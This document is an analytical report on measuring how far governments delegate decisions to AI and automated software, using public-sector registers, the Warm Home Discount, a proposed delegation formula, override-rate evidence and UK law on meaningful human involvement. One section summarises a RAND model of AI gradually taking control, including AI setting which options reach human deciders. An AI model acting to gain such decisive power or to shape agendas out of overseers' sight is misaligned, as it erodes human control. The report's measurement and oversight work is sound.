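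Unlike the dates in most registers, the tracker shows when an agency changed its description of its AI. But its count of changes is a poor measure of delegation, because a single new tool can lead to several edits and an agency can expand its use of a tool without editing anything. The tracker also compares wording across agencies to identify text copied from templates, which is probably little evidence of what a particular agency does.

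Australia's legislation offers another starting point, because it authorises certain agencies to automate decisions. Mondaq reports that the Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 such agencies in October 2025. The review, OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, defined automation broadly enough to include benefit and tax calculators. A list of the legal powers to automate decisions would show where software may lawfully decide cases, including software that nobody calls AI. It could reveal programmes that an AI register had missed, though it would not show how often agencies use the powers.

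### The European Union's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will create a database of high-risk systems across its member countries. Suppliers will have to register these systems, and public bodies will have to register their own use before it begins. A public body's entry will contain its contact details, a link to the supplier's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where one is required, its data protection impact assessment.

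This structure could solve the Dutch problem of repeated entries. If 60 municipalities used the same high-risk system, the database should contain one entry from the supplier and 60 linked entries from the municipalities. Researchers could then count the distinct systems and see how many public bodies rely on each, and therefore how many a fault in one system might affect.

The database will still provide only part of the data needed to measure delegation. Public bodies do not have to enter the number of decisions, the override rate or the total for the programme. The public will not see entries on policing, migration, asylum or border control, and simple rule-based software will mostly fall outside the definition of AI. Peljto and colleagues could not test whether the German platforms would work with the database because it was not yet available.

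Amendments in 2026 moved the start date of the Act's rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance if they have not significantly changed them. The number of entries will therefore probably rise sharply in the first few years as bodies register systems they already have, much as it did in Britain and the Netherlands.

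## Calculating the share of decisions passed to AI from register data

The Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the electricity bills of low-income households in Great Britain. The UK government's list of algorithmic records has one entry for the discount's "models to help determine household eligibility" and one for an online calculator for the interest on late invoices. But the discount went to 5.52 million households in 2025/26, according to DESNZ's *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026), so counting decisions gives a very different result from counting entries.

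### One entry, 5.3 million automatic awards

The figure of 5.52 million is an upper limit on the number of automated awards, because some households had to ask for theirs. According to the methodology that accompanies the figures, *Warm Home Discount statistics* (2026), DWP applies the eligibility rules to its benefit records, then looks for each eligible household in energy companies' customer data. If it finds a match, the company must pay and the household does nothing. If it finds none, perhaps because the household has moved or the bill is in someone else's name, the household gets a letter inviting it to contact a helpline. Once the helpline confirms that the household is eligible, it sends the company an "Instruction to Pay".

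About 5.3 million households, or 96 per cent of recipients, received the Warm Home Discount automatically, and 224,000 received it after contacting the helpline. *Establishing eligibility under the Warm Home Discount*, a government privacy notice from January 2025, lists the automatic awards under automated decision-making and describes the other cases as not solely automated. According to *Contacting the Warm Home Discount helpline privacy notice*, callers' data "is not subject to automated decision making". However, the helpline receives data from DESNZ to help establish eligibility, so some of the 224,000 awards may be assisted decisions.

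A hypothetical register lists the discount, the fictional council's tool for allocating school places, and GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions from government guidance. Only the discount involves automated decisions, so one entry in three is automated. The school tool assists with 3,000 decisions a year and the chatbot makes none, so 96 per cent of decisions are automated.

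Other official lists have the same weakness. The *Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* page in the government's register of data-sharing agreements lists at least nine agreements for the discount's helpline in 2023/24 alone. The scheme therefore looks tiny in one register and large in another because they list different things.

The 96 per cent figure greatly overstates how much power has moved to software. The matching follows fixed rules, and a minister must publish the main criteria for each scheme year in an eligibility statement, *Warm Home Discount*. Software checks whether a household is on the right benefit, which leaves hardly any room for judgement. Until 2025, most working-age households in England and Wales also needed a high energy cost score, which DESNZ estimated from their homes' characteristics.

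The government dropped the score for winter 2025/26 and opened the scheme to any household on a qualifying means-tested benefit. The number of recipients rose by 71 per cent, while the automatic share stayed at 96 per cent. Automated awards therefore increased by about 2.2 million, even though the system no longer included the part most like a judgement.

These statistics count payments, so they leave out the households that the matching missed. *Continuing the Warm Home Discount Scheme impact assessment* estimated that about 6 million households would be eligible in 2025/26, and DESNZ puts the number paid at about 5.7 million, including an estimate for Scottish applicants. Both numbers are rough, but the gap of about 300,000 may include eligible households that the software failed to match and that never contacted the helpline. A delegation measure should probably count these households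 as automated refusals, since they missed out on £150 without an official looking at their case.

The share can vary a lot within one policy, as it does in Scotland. Low-income pensioners there receive the discount much as they do in England, but other households apply to their energy company, which can add its own criteria with the regulator's approval. About 94,000 Scottish households received the discount through the pensioner group in 2025/26, and about 186,000 through applications the year before. If the second figure stayed about the same, at most about a third of Scottish awards were automatic. Public officials didn't necessarily decide the rest, because the companies handle the applications and may use their own software.

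### A formula for the delegation share

The following formula illustrates one way to calculate a delegation share and is not an established index:

D = Σ w(A + λR) / Σ wN

D is the delegation share, and Σ means adding up the results for every type of decision, such as housing benefit claims or parking fines. For each type, N is the total number of decisions in the period, A is the number that were automated and R is the number that were AI-assisted. Decisions that officials make without any system count only towards N.

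The weight w reflects the stakes of a decision and the discretion it involves. The parameter λ (lambda) measures the system's influence on assisted decisions, from 0 if officials would have reached the same results without the system to 1 if the system in effect determines the result. Both w and λ can differ between types of decision.

Suppose a department makes a million decisions a year. Software makes 600,000 of them, and officials make 300,000 with a system's help and 100,000 unaided. If every decision has the same weight, D is 0.60 when λ is 0 and 0.90 when λ is 1. The department could publish this range without knowing how its staff use the system's recommendations.

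Suppose the 600,000 automated decisions are parking permit renewals, while the other 400,000 are claims that require judgement. An analyst gives each renewal a weight of 0.1 and each claim a weight of 1. The renewals then count as 60,000 in both the numerator and the denominator, and the denominator falls to 460,000. D is now between 0.13 (60,000/460,000) and 0.78 (360,000/460,000).

| Weight of a routine renewal | D if λ = 0 | D if λ = 0.5 | D if λ = 1 |
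|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Lowering the weight of routine decisions makes the result much more dependent on λ. The gap between the lowest and highest values of D is 0.30 with equal weights, but 0.65 when routine decisions have a weight of 0.1. The gap grows because assisted decisions then make up most of the weighted total, and these are the decisions where it is hardest to tell from a register who is really deciding. Researchers would need evidence about officials' behaviour to estimate λ, and no choice of weights can make up for that missing evidence.

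The result also depends on whether A and R include software that only follows written rules. The Warm Home Discount would dominate a measure of all automation and might disappear from one limited to AI. Publishing both versions would be best, because the broader one shows how many decisions officials no longer make, and the narrower one shows how many of those have gone to systems that learned their rules from data.

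### Why the weights must be public

A department can correctly report that software settles 60 per cent of its decisions or 13 per cent, depending on how it weights them. If it published only one figure, readers could not tell whether a low number reflected human control or meant that the department gave little weight to the decisions it had automated. It should therefore publish both the weights and the unweighted counts, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can redo the calculation.

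Nobody has an objective scale for the weights. The impact points in Canada's assessment would be a rough starting point for weighting the stakes. To estimate discretion, researchers could give the same files to several officials separately and see how often they disagree. If they nearly always agree, the rules probably leave them little discretion. But some disagreement will be due to mistakes, so this method would tend to overstate discretion.

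A decision can also have high stakes but involve little discretion. A strict income limit leaves an official no choice, but a family can still lose its benefit. The British register includes the algorithms that allocate donated organs, where the stakes are very high. If their rules were so precise that doctors rarely disagreed about the result, a single weight would have to be a compromise between the high stakes and the low discretion. Two separate weights, and two versions of D, would be clearer.

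A big programme can dominate the total even if its decisions have a low weight. At a weight of 0.01, the 5.52 million discounts would count as much as 55,200 decisions with a weight of 1. A government should therefore also publish D for each programme, so that readers can see whether a change in the total came from asylum claims or energy bills.

The weight has to depend on the type of decision, not on how the department makes it. Otherwise a department could automate a difficult decision and treat it as routine because software handles it. Suppose the department automates 50,000 of its assisted claims. If they keep their original weight of 1, the lowest value of D rises from 0.13 to 0.24. If the department gives them the weight of a permit renewal, it rises only to 0.16.

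Changes in the mix of programmes can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose a government has only two programmes, the Warm Home Discount and another in which officials make 2 million decisions a year unaided. Expanding the discount would have raised the government's unweighted automated share from about 59 per cent in 2024/25 to 70 per cent in 2025/26, although neither programme changed how it made decisions. Statisticians deal with a similar problem in price indices by keeping the basket of goods fixed, and using each programme's 2024/25 number of decisions for both years would likewise keep the share at about 59 per cent.

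The 70 per cent figure is better for estimating how often people encounter automated decisions, and the 59 per cent figure for judging whether departments are handing over more of their work.

### Lessons from an index of delegation by legislatures

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in measuring how much power legislatures give to government agencies. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran read 257 American bills and coded whether each one delegated authority and to whom, according to the study notes on adambrown.info. The bills contained an average of 12.8 delegating provisions.

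Epstein and O'Halloran also recorded the constraints that Congress put on each delegation, such as deadlines, spending limits, reports, public hearings and appeals procedures. Their discretion index starts with how much a law delegates and deducts for these constraints. An agency that receives broad powers but must hold hearings and report to Congress therefore scores lower than one with the same powers and no such duties.

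They found that laws with more delegation also tended to have more constraints. A simple count of delegated powers would therefore exaggerate how much freedom agencies had gained. The same may be true of AI if governments attach their strictest safeguards to their most powerful systems, as Canada's Directive requires. Human review reduces D only if it lowers λ, and appeals have no effect on D. Governments could correct for this by publishing, alongside D, the number of decisions that people reversed on appeal.

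Constraints on software are harder to code than constraints in a law. If a statute requires a public hearing, the text is good evidence that the agency has to hold one. A statement in a register that staff can override a system is much weaker evidence that they ever do. A small team could still read and code the whole British register, because it has fewer records than Epstein and O'Halloran had bills.

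Their index counts provisions, so, like a count of register entries, it can give a minor power as much weight as a major one. It also covers only a small part of legislation. A law that grants an agency little formal power could matter a great deal if the agency uses that power often.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from who has the power to settle a decision. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if every member is needed to settle the outcome.

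One proposal includes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. It also distinguishes three ways in which AI could reduce people's control. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

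Suppose a panel of five officials decides disputed housing claims by majority vote. Any three can decide a claim, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions, all human. Disenfranchisement occurs if the agency shrinks the panel to three officials, two of whom are then enough to decide. Enfranchisement occurs if the agency instead gives two of the five seats to AI systems, which leaves only one of the ten coalitions all human. Under agenda control, the five officials keep their seats and votes but software chooses which claims or remedies they discuss, so a count of seats would show no change.

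The delegation share measures disenfranchisement best, because A rises whenever software takes over a decision completely. Enfranchisement would appear as assisted decisions with a substantial λ. The formula largely misses agenda control, especially in policy decisions, because nobody counts the options a system leaves out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms and "practically invisible".

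Thinking about coalitions reveals a distinction that a count of decisions misses. DWP's software seems able to approve some requests for Universal Credit advances by itself, but only an official can refuse one. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the software is decisive for approval but not for refusal. A register could record this without any mathematics by listing the outcomes each system can bring about alone.

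In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A government in which one small group of people decided everything would also meet that condition. It therefore measures concentrated power, and an analyst would still have to check whether the coalition was made up of people or AI. Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to recover from such a state because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

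D does not measure whether a government could return decisions to people. Two departments might each have a D of 0.9, but if one still had 500 trained caseworkers and the other had none, only the first could quickly do so. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. To apply such minimums, a government could set a maximum D for each type of decision and check whether its departments stayed below it.

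### What registers would need to add

Existing registers contain some of the data needed to calculate D, such as the scale field in the British register, but none contains all of it. The following fields would supply the missing data. The estimates of effort are rough because no government has published the cost of collecting this data.

| New field | Who could supply it | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
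| All decisions of this type in the year | The programme's statisticians | Low where official statistics exist |
| Automated decisions, with approvals and refusals separate | The team that runs the system | Low if its logs show whether an official handled the case |
| AI-assisted decisions | The team that runs the system | Low to moderate |
| Recommendations that officials rejected | The team responsible for case files | High if the software does not keep both the recommendation and the final decision |
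| Outcomes the system can bring about alone | Policy and legal staff | Low |
| Stakes and discretion | Policy and legal staff, with outside reviewers | High, because they will often disagree |
| Changes in the division of work, with dates | The technical team | Low |
| Staff who could take over the work | Operational managers | Moderate |

DESNZ already publishes the first two figures for the Warm Home Discount, except for the refusals, but readers have to find them in a separate statistical release. The fictional council's count of overrides suggests that the government considers it realistic to ask for that figure. Registers could start by linking to such figures where they exist.

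Private suppliers hold some of the data. The UK government advises teams to tell reluctant suppliers that the form asks only for a high-level description and will not compromise their intellectual property. This may persuade a supplier to describe its model, but it is less likely to persuade one to share usage figures, which a competitor could use to estimate the supplier's costs or income. Departments would be more likely to get these figures if they required them in the contract.

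The form would also need a strict definition of a decision. One British entry covers a service that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day and flags people who may need urgent help. Over 250 working days, that is more than 6 million letters, more than the number of Warm Home Discounts. Like DWP's flags on urgent messages, these flags do not decide claims, so they should not be counted in A. They belong in R only if they feed into an identifiable decision.

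Some decisions do not happen every year. Another model in the register supports the valuation of 1.5 million homes in Wales for a 2028 council tax revaluation. If the government counted each valuation as a decision in that year, D could jump and then fall back, even though the valuations would affect people's tax bills for years. Averaging D over several years would avoid this.

Filling in the fields would take little time. Even if each record needed three to five hours a year, as long as a whole British record takes to write, updating all 155 British records would take 465 to 775 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Changing old case-management software to store the system's recommendations would probably cost far more. Starting with a few large programmes would be sensible, because they may account for most decisions.

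### How missing and mislabelled systems distort the result

Missing systems can make D too low or too high, depending on where the total number of decisions comes from. Suppose the invented department registers the software behind its 600,000 automated decisions but not the system that assists officials with 300,000 others. An analyst who takes the total of one million from official statistics will assume that officials made those 300,000 decisions unaided. The unweighted range of 0.60 to 0.90 then becomes a single value, 0.60, which looks more precise but leaves out the assisted decisions.

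An analyst without official statistics might count only the decisions in the register towards N. If both systems are registered, this leaves out the 100,000 unaided decisions and raises the range to between 0.67 and 1. If only the automated system is registered, D is 1, and the department seems to have handed every decision to software. N must therefore come from a source that covers all the programme's decisions, including those made without software.

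Adjusting for the register's coverage cannot correct either error. In this example, the register contains one of the department's two systems, so its coverage is 50 per cent, but that system handles two-thirds of the decisions that involve software. Doubling the registered system's decisions to account for the missing system would give 1.2 million, more than the department makes in a year.

Relabelling is harder to detect because no system is missing from the register. The department could require an official to click "approve" on batches of permit renewals and then report all 600,000 as AI-assisted. The lowest value of D would fall from 0.60 to 0, while the highest would remain 0.90. If the official never reads the renewals, the true λ for them is close to 1 and the correct value of D has barely changed. A department that reported only the lowest value could still claim to have restored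 human control.

Departments have reasons to publish less than a full entry. The UK government warns teams that publishing a record "may invite attention and scrutiny from the public and media", particularly if the use is high-profile or the public has not heard of it before. It advises them to get approval from senior leaders and communications staff and to prepare for questions from the press. The people responsible for the most controversial systems therefore have the most to lose from a full entry, and staff whose job is to protect the department's reputation review the wording.

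Departments also have incentives to report their tools. The government says that a good record can pre-empt freedom of information requests, and that writing one can help a team notice problems with its tool early. A department that wants credit for modernising might exaggerate by describing simple software as AI or counting every use as a decision. If a welfare agency under-reports because it fears bad publicity and a technology ministry over-reports to look innovative, comparisons between them would be unreliable.

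If ministers promised to keep D below 0.5, departments could meet the target by splitting an automated process into steps and giving an official a minor role in the last one. They could also tell staff to reject a fixed proportion of recommendations, which would raise the override rate but probably make some decisions worse. D is likely to be more accurate if departments' budgets don't depend on it.

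### Correcting the figures with sample audits

Auditors could check a department's figures without reviewing all of its decisions. They would draw a random sample of completed cases and use the files and computer logs to work out who or what decided each one. Suppose a department reports that 400,000 of its million decisions were automated, but auditors find no sign of an official's involvement in 600 of 1,000 sampled cases. The best estimate is then 600,000 automated decisions, with a margin of error of about 30,000, so the department's figure is clearly too low.

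A simple random sample would mostly contain routine cases. If 5,000 of the million decisions were asylum claims, the sample would include about five of them, too few to learn much about asylum decisions. The auditors could instead draw 300 asylum cases separately and give each type of decision its correct share when they calculated the total. They should sample most heavily where the weights are high, since errors there affect D the most.

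To find systems missing from the register, auditors would have to choose programmes at random, rather than entries from the register, then look through contracts and ask staff about all the software they use. Asking staff is probably not enough, because officials at the American tax agency did not know that one of their contractors used AI. If the auditors found 30 relevant systems in the sampled programmes and only 12 were in the register, they could estimate its coverage at 40 per cent. They could also record how many decisions each of the 18 missing systems affected, which would be more useful for correcting D.

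The UK government strongly recommends that public bodies complete a record for exempt systems, even when they cannot publish any of it. Auditors with security clearance could add up the decisions in those unpublished records and release a single total for a group of agencies. Readers would learn how much the published figure leaves out, but not which systems the agencies use.

Examining 1,000 files at half an hour each would take 500 hours. The result would still be incomplete, because the reasons in a file signed by an official may have come from a chatbot on the official's own phone. The auditors could look for signs of this by checking the logs for how long a file was open and by interviewing some of the officials soon after their decisions.

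RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux wants to track how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and whether a system has authority over one task or many. A department that had already sampled its past cases would have figures for at least the first two measures, and could compare them with figures from after it introduced a new model.

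## What such a measure would say about human control

A government can pass decisions to software without anyone losing control. The Warm Home Discount has a very high delegation share, but ministers still set the rules. Most households that receive the discount no longer have to ask for it, and few people would call the recipients disempowered.

A short online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, makes this objection to adoption figures in general, arguing that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment don't distinguish uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would be pleased to have the work done for them.

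The post suggests adding other evidence to adoption figures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Interviewers could ask whether staff can predict what a system will do, whether they can get the particular result they want, and whether they feel less in control. The answers could reveal differences that the delegation share would miss. For example, two benefit offices might both have a share of 0.8, but staff in one might say that software has taken over data entry and that they now spend an hour on each disputed claim, while staff in the other say that they cannot explain the refusals they sign.

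The objection is correct, but it doesn't settle whose power matters. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software may give ministers closer control over every decision, but it also makes the state less dependent on its officials. Under the part of Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis that concerns this dependence, adopting the software is itself part of the loss of human control, even if the public likes the new service.

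A rising share can also help researchers choose which programmes to study. Suppose a government published the share for 200 programmes, and it rose from 0.2 to 0.7 for disability claims but barely changed elsewhere. Researchers with enough money to study five programmes should include disability claims. They should also include one or two programmes with a low share, in case chatbots are shaping officials' options there.

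### How officials respond to algorithmic advice

Departments often answer concerns about automation by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. Studies of officials have found more mixed results.

A trial in a large Colorado county found that child protection workers could benefit from a risk score without deferring to it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five people who decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm used mostly the family's past contact with the agency to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and the researchers randomly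 chose the households whose scores the teams could see. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

Access to the scores did not change the overall rate of investigation, and teams investigated high-scoring children hardly more often than low-scoring ones. Yet children whose scores teams could see later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046). Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped teams spend less effort on looking up a family's history and more on what had changed.

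The conditions favoured independent judgement. Managers had trained the workers not to decide by the score alone, and the workers knew about the current allegation, which was not an input to the algorithm. They also discussed each case as a group. The tool gave them a score but no recommended decision to override. An official who works alone through a queue of recommended refusals would probably find it harder to disagree with the tool.

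Evidence from courts shows how agreement can differ from influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial, followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that giving judges the same assessment had little overall effect on their decisions in a randomised trial. Both results make sense if judges would usually have reached the recommended decision anyway. The evidence is thin, however. Only one judge took part in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that Raji and Liu (2025) reanalysed in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*.

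Judges in Virginia departed from defendants' risk scores by being lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. But *Man and machine* notes that a defendant's race, employment and marital status also predicted when judges departed from the scores. Overrides are therefore evidence that a person is deciding, but not that the decisions are fair.

The effort needed to correct an AI also affects human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. The participants were not officials, but DOGE's deregulation tool put staff in a similar position by requiring more writing to keep a rule than to delete it.

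Training may help people resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to it than a similar sample of the public. Cadets may differ from the public in other ways, so training is only one possible explanation.

### A benefits department's warning about its own tool

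One British register entry, DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, acknowledges the risk of rubber-stamping. It describes a tool used for a benefit for people whose health limits their work. Claimants describe their conditions in their own words, and a language model finds the closest match on DWP's official list. Other software registers the claim with that match. An agent reviews the case only after the claim is registered, then decides whether to award the benefit.

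An older version compared spellings and could match chronic fatigue to chronic renal failure. It matched only 35 per cent of conditions correctly. The new model matched 87 per cent correctly in a test of 360 cases, and DWP now reports a monthly average of 91.4 per cent.

DWP lists the risk that human review "is not meaningful". In response, it trains agents not to simply accept the match and puts a task on their screens telling them to check it. *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, uses the tool to argue that superficial human involvement is likely to spread through the public sector. DWP's warning does not show that agents have stopped checking, and the department deserves some credit for publishing it.

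Comparing the accuracy figure with how often agents change matches could show whether they catch the model's errors. If 91.4 per cent of matches are correct, agents should be changing about 86 in every 1,000. They are probably catching most of the errors if they change 80, and missing most if they change only 10. The test works only if DWP measures accuracy independently, because counting every match that agents leave alone as correct would make the model look better when agents check carelessly. DWP does not explain how it calculates the average. It also says that staff had not carried out a planned check of live matches because they seemed content with the tool's accuracy.

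### Why the override rate misleads

Officials can follow nearly all of a system's recommendations even if it has little net effect on their decisions. Suppose they follow 950 out of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 5 per cent. If they would have reached the recommended result in 900 of the 1,000 cases without the system, it has produced a net shift of only 5 percentage points.

Another agency could have the same override rate and a much more influential system.

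| Per 1,000 cases | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Officials follow the recommendation | 950 | 950 |
| Officials would have reached that result unaided | 900 | 400 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Net shift towards the recommendation | 5 points | 55 points |
| Potential disagreements in which officials gave way | At least 50% | At least 92% |

The last row compares the net shift with the number of cases in which officials would otherwise have disagreed: 50 out of 100 at the first agency and 550 out of 600 at the second. The percentages are minimums because a recommendation can also lead officials to disagree when they would otherwise have agreed. At the first agency, recommendations might have changed disagreement to agreement in 70 cases and agreement to disagreement in 20, which also gives a total of 950 agreements. The system would then have changed 90 results, not 50.

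Raji and Liu make the same distinction in their model of a judge. A judge may follow a recommendation because it matches her own view or because she gives way to it, so the rate of agreement is at least as high as her responsiveness to the advice. The rate at which officials give way is the better guide to λ, the delegation formula's measure of influence, because it reaches 100 per cent when the system in effect determines the result. The net shift is better for estimating how much the system changed the overall pattern of decisions.

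### Withholding the recommendation at random

A department can hide some of the software's recommendations to estimate what officials would have decided without seeing them. For example, the software would produce a recommendation for each of 2,000 cases, but officials would see it in only 1,000, chosen at random. If their decisions matched the recommendation in 95 per cent of the visible cases and 90 per cent of the hidden ones, seeing it would have raised agreement by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 5,300 cases in each group.

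DWP already hides its fraud scores from staff who review Universal Credit advances. In the register entry for that model, DWP says it was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample in 2024/25. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, which followed a three-year investigation of another benefits algorithm, reported that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-risk cases without their scores. These arrangements show that withholding scores is practical, but they cannot measure how much a visible score would sway staff, because staff never see one. The software also still influences whose case gets reviewed, which can matter to a claimant waiting for money.

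Hiding recommendations in only some cases can distort estimates of their influence. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge saw the risk score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu argue that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees scores only half the time may ignore them. She may also apply what she has learned from the scores to cases without them. Either reaction would make the advice look less influential than it would be in everyday use. Officials may also respond less as they see more high-risk flags or more mistakes.

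Departments could reduce this problem by varying how often different officials see recommendations, for example in a quarter of cases for some and all cases for others, but this would require many officials. The Colorado trial found no significant effect of the scores on decisions about children in the other group, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Even a perfect trial would compare assisted officials with today's unaided officials, who may have lost some of their skill after years of using the software.

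Useful advice may prevent harm, so withholding it raises an ethical problem. If the Colorado estimate is right, there were about three more injury admissions per 100 children when teams could not see the children's scores. Nobody knew this beforehand, so withholding the scores was easier to justify then than it would be now. Hiding DWP's flags on messages from claimants at risk of harm would be hard to defend at any time. A trial of routine document checks, with a quick correction for anyone it disadvantages, would be much safer.

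Law also limits the comparison. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. They estimated its results instead, and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone. In Britain, public bodies must also have due regard to equality, according to an article on automated benefit decisions in the barristers' magazine Counsel. A department would therefore need to consider, for example, whether hiding advice could disadvantage disabled claimants.

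Some alternatives avoid withholding advice:

- Officials could record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, which would show how often they changed their minds. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research finding that this also reduces over-reliance, although people prefer designs that do not require it.
- Where two scores are equally defensible, a department could show one at random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* used this approach in college admissions. It tests sensitivity to the score, but has no unaided group.
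- Auditors could insert invented cases with obvious errors and count how many officials catch, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. A commenter on the post warned that this misses institutional failures, such as staff who spot an error but fear liability if they act on it.

### The legal test of meaningful human involvement

Until February 2026, UK data protection law generally prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The main exceptions were for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

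Under the new law, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains this test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, someone must review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. This must happen for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either.

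The requirement that human involvement be more than token is older than the Act. A Dutch court applied a similar idea to Uber's dismissal of drivers by software. According to Computer Weekly's account of the ruling, Uber's employees did not necessarily know enough to influence the outcome beyond what the software suggested.

The test could still change. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, notes that ministers can specify which activities fall inside or outside the definition. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in mid-November 2026.

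The law affects what organisations report as automated. Shoosmiths explains that under the old rules, public bodies had an incentive to include a person in the process so that the prohibition would not apply. That incentive has largely gone, except where decisions use sensitive information such as health data or ethnicity. DWP's medical matching tool handles health conditions, so DWP still has a reason to keep a human agent involved. Elsewhere, a department might remove a reviewer who was only clicking "approve" and start reporting the decisions as automated. The reported share of automated decisions would then rise sharply, even though the software's influence had hardly changed.

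Other organisations may keep calling their systems "decision support" because people affected by a fully automated decision have rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. Only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making such decisions in 2024, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO explains that many organisations use the "decision support" label because a person is still involved. In finance, 55 per cent of AI applications involved some automated decision-making but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous, so the count depends heavily on the definition used.

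The ICO's draft also suggests that software may not be making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set. A shop's card reader, for example, only applies the shop's choice of which cards to accept. On that reading, the automatic Warm Home Discounts might not count as automated decisions. A delegation measure should therefore use its own definition and record whether an official judged the individual case.

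Official statements that people make the decisions need similar care. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal found that DWP staff check the risks its counter-fraud profiling flags and that AI does not make decisions alone. But the case was about whether DWP had to release its data protection assessments, and the hearing took place in May 2024. The tribunal did not test whether the checks would meet the new standard.

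According to Counsel, the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for operating them. An official could be legally responsible for a system that decides a million claims and have read none of the claims. Counsel suggests that a fully automated process with little oversight could still be unlawful.

### Signs of control that a share cannot capture

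Successful appeals show that people can still reverse decisions made by software. A department should publish the number of refusals, appeals and successful appeals. If 1,000 of 10,000 refused claimants appeal and 400 win, the original decisions were often poor, but the appeal process works. If only 20 appeal, the decisions may be good, or claimants may not know how to challenge them. The department should also report whether a person or the same software decides the appeals.

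Governments can keep the power to change the rules even when nearly all decisions are automated. For example, ministers widened eligibility for the Warm Home Discount for winter 2025/26, although nearly all awards were automatic. They would have much less control if only a supplier understood the software and each change took two years. An agency could record who must agree to a change and how long the last one took.

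Whether an agency can switch a system off depends on whether its staff can do the work without it. The Colorado trial included an accidental test of this. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children whose scores the teams should have been able to see. The teams made their decisions without the scores, and these children's outcomes were similar to those in the group without scores. Those workers had plenty of practice, because the trial required them to handle many cases unaided.

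DWP could probably manage without its medical matching tool, but it would struggle if it had to switch off many of its automations at once. Between July 2020 and February 2025, the tool processed over 780,000 cases and saved 42,500 hours, which is the work of five or six full-time employees over that period. But Counsel quotes a DWP minister's statement that the department's automations had together handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours over an unspecified period. At 1,700 hours a year, that is 2,000 years of full-time work for one person.

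An agency would need enough staff who still knew how to judge a claim. It could test this by turning a system off for a day in a low-risk service and recording the delays and errors. Hiding a small random sample of recommendations from staff throughout the year would also give them regular practice at deciding without them.
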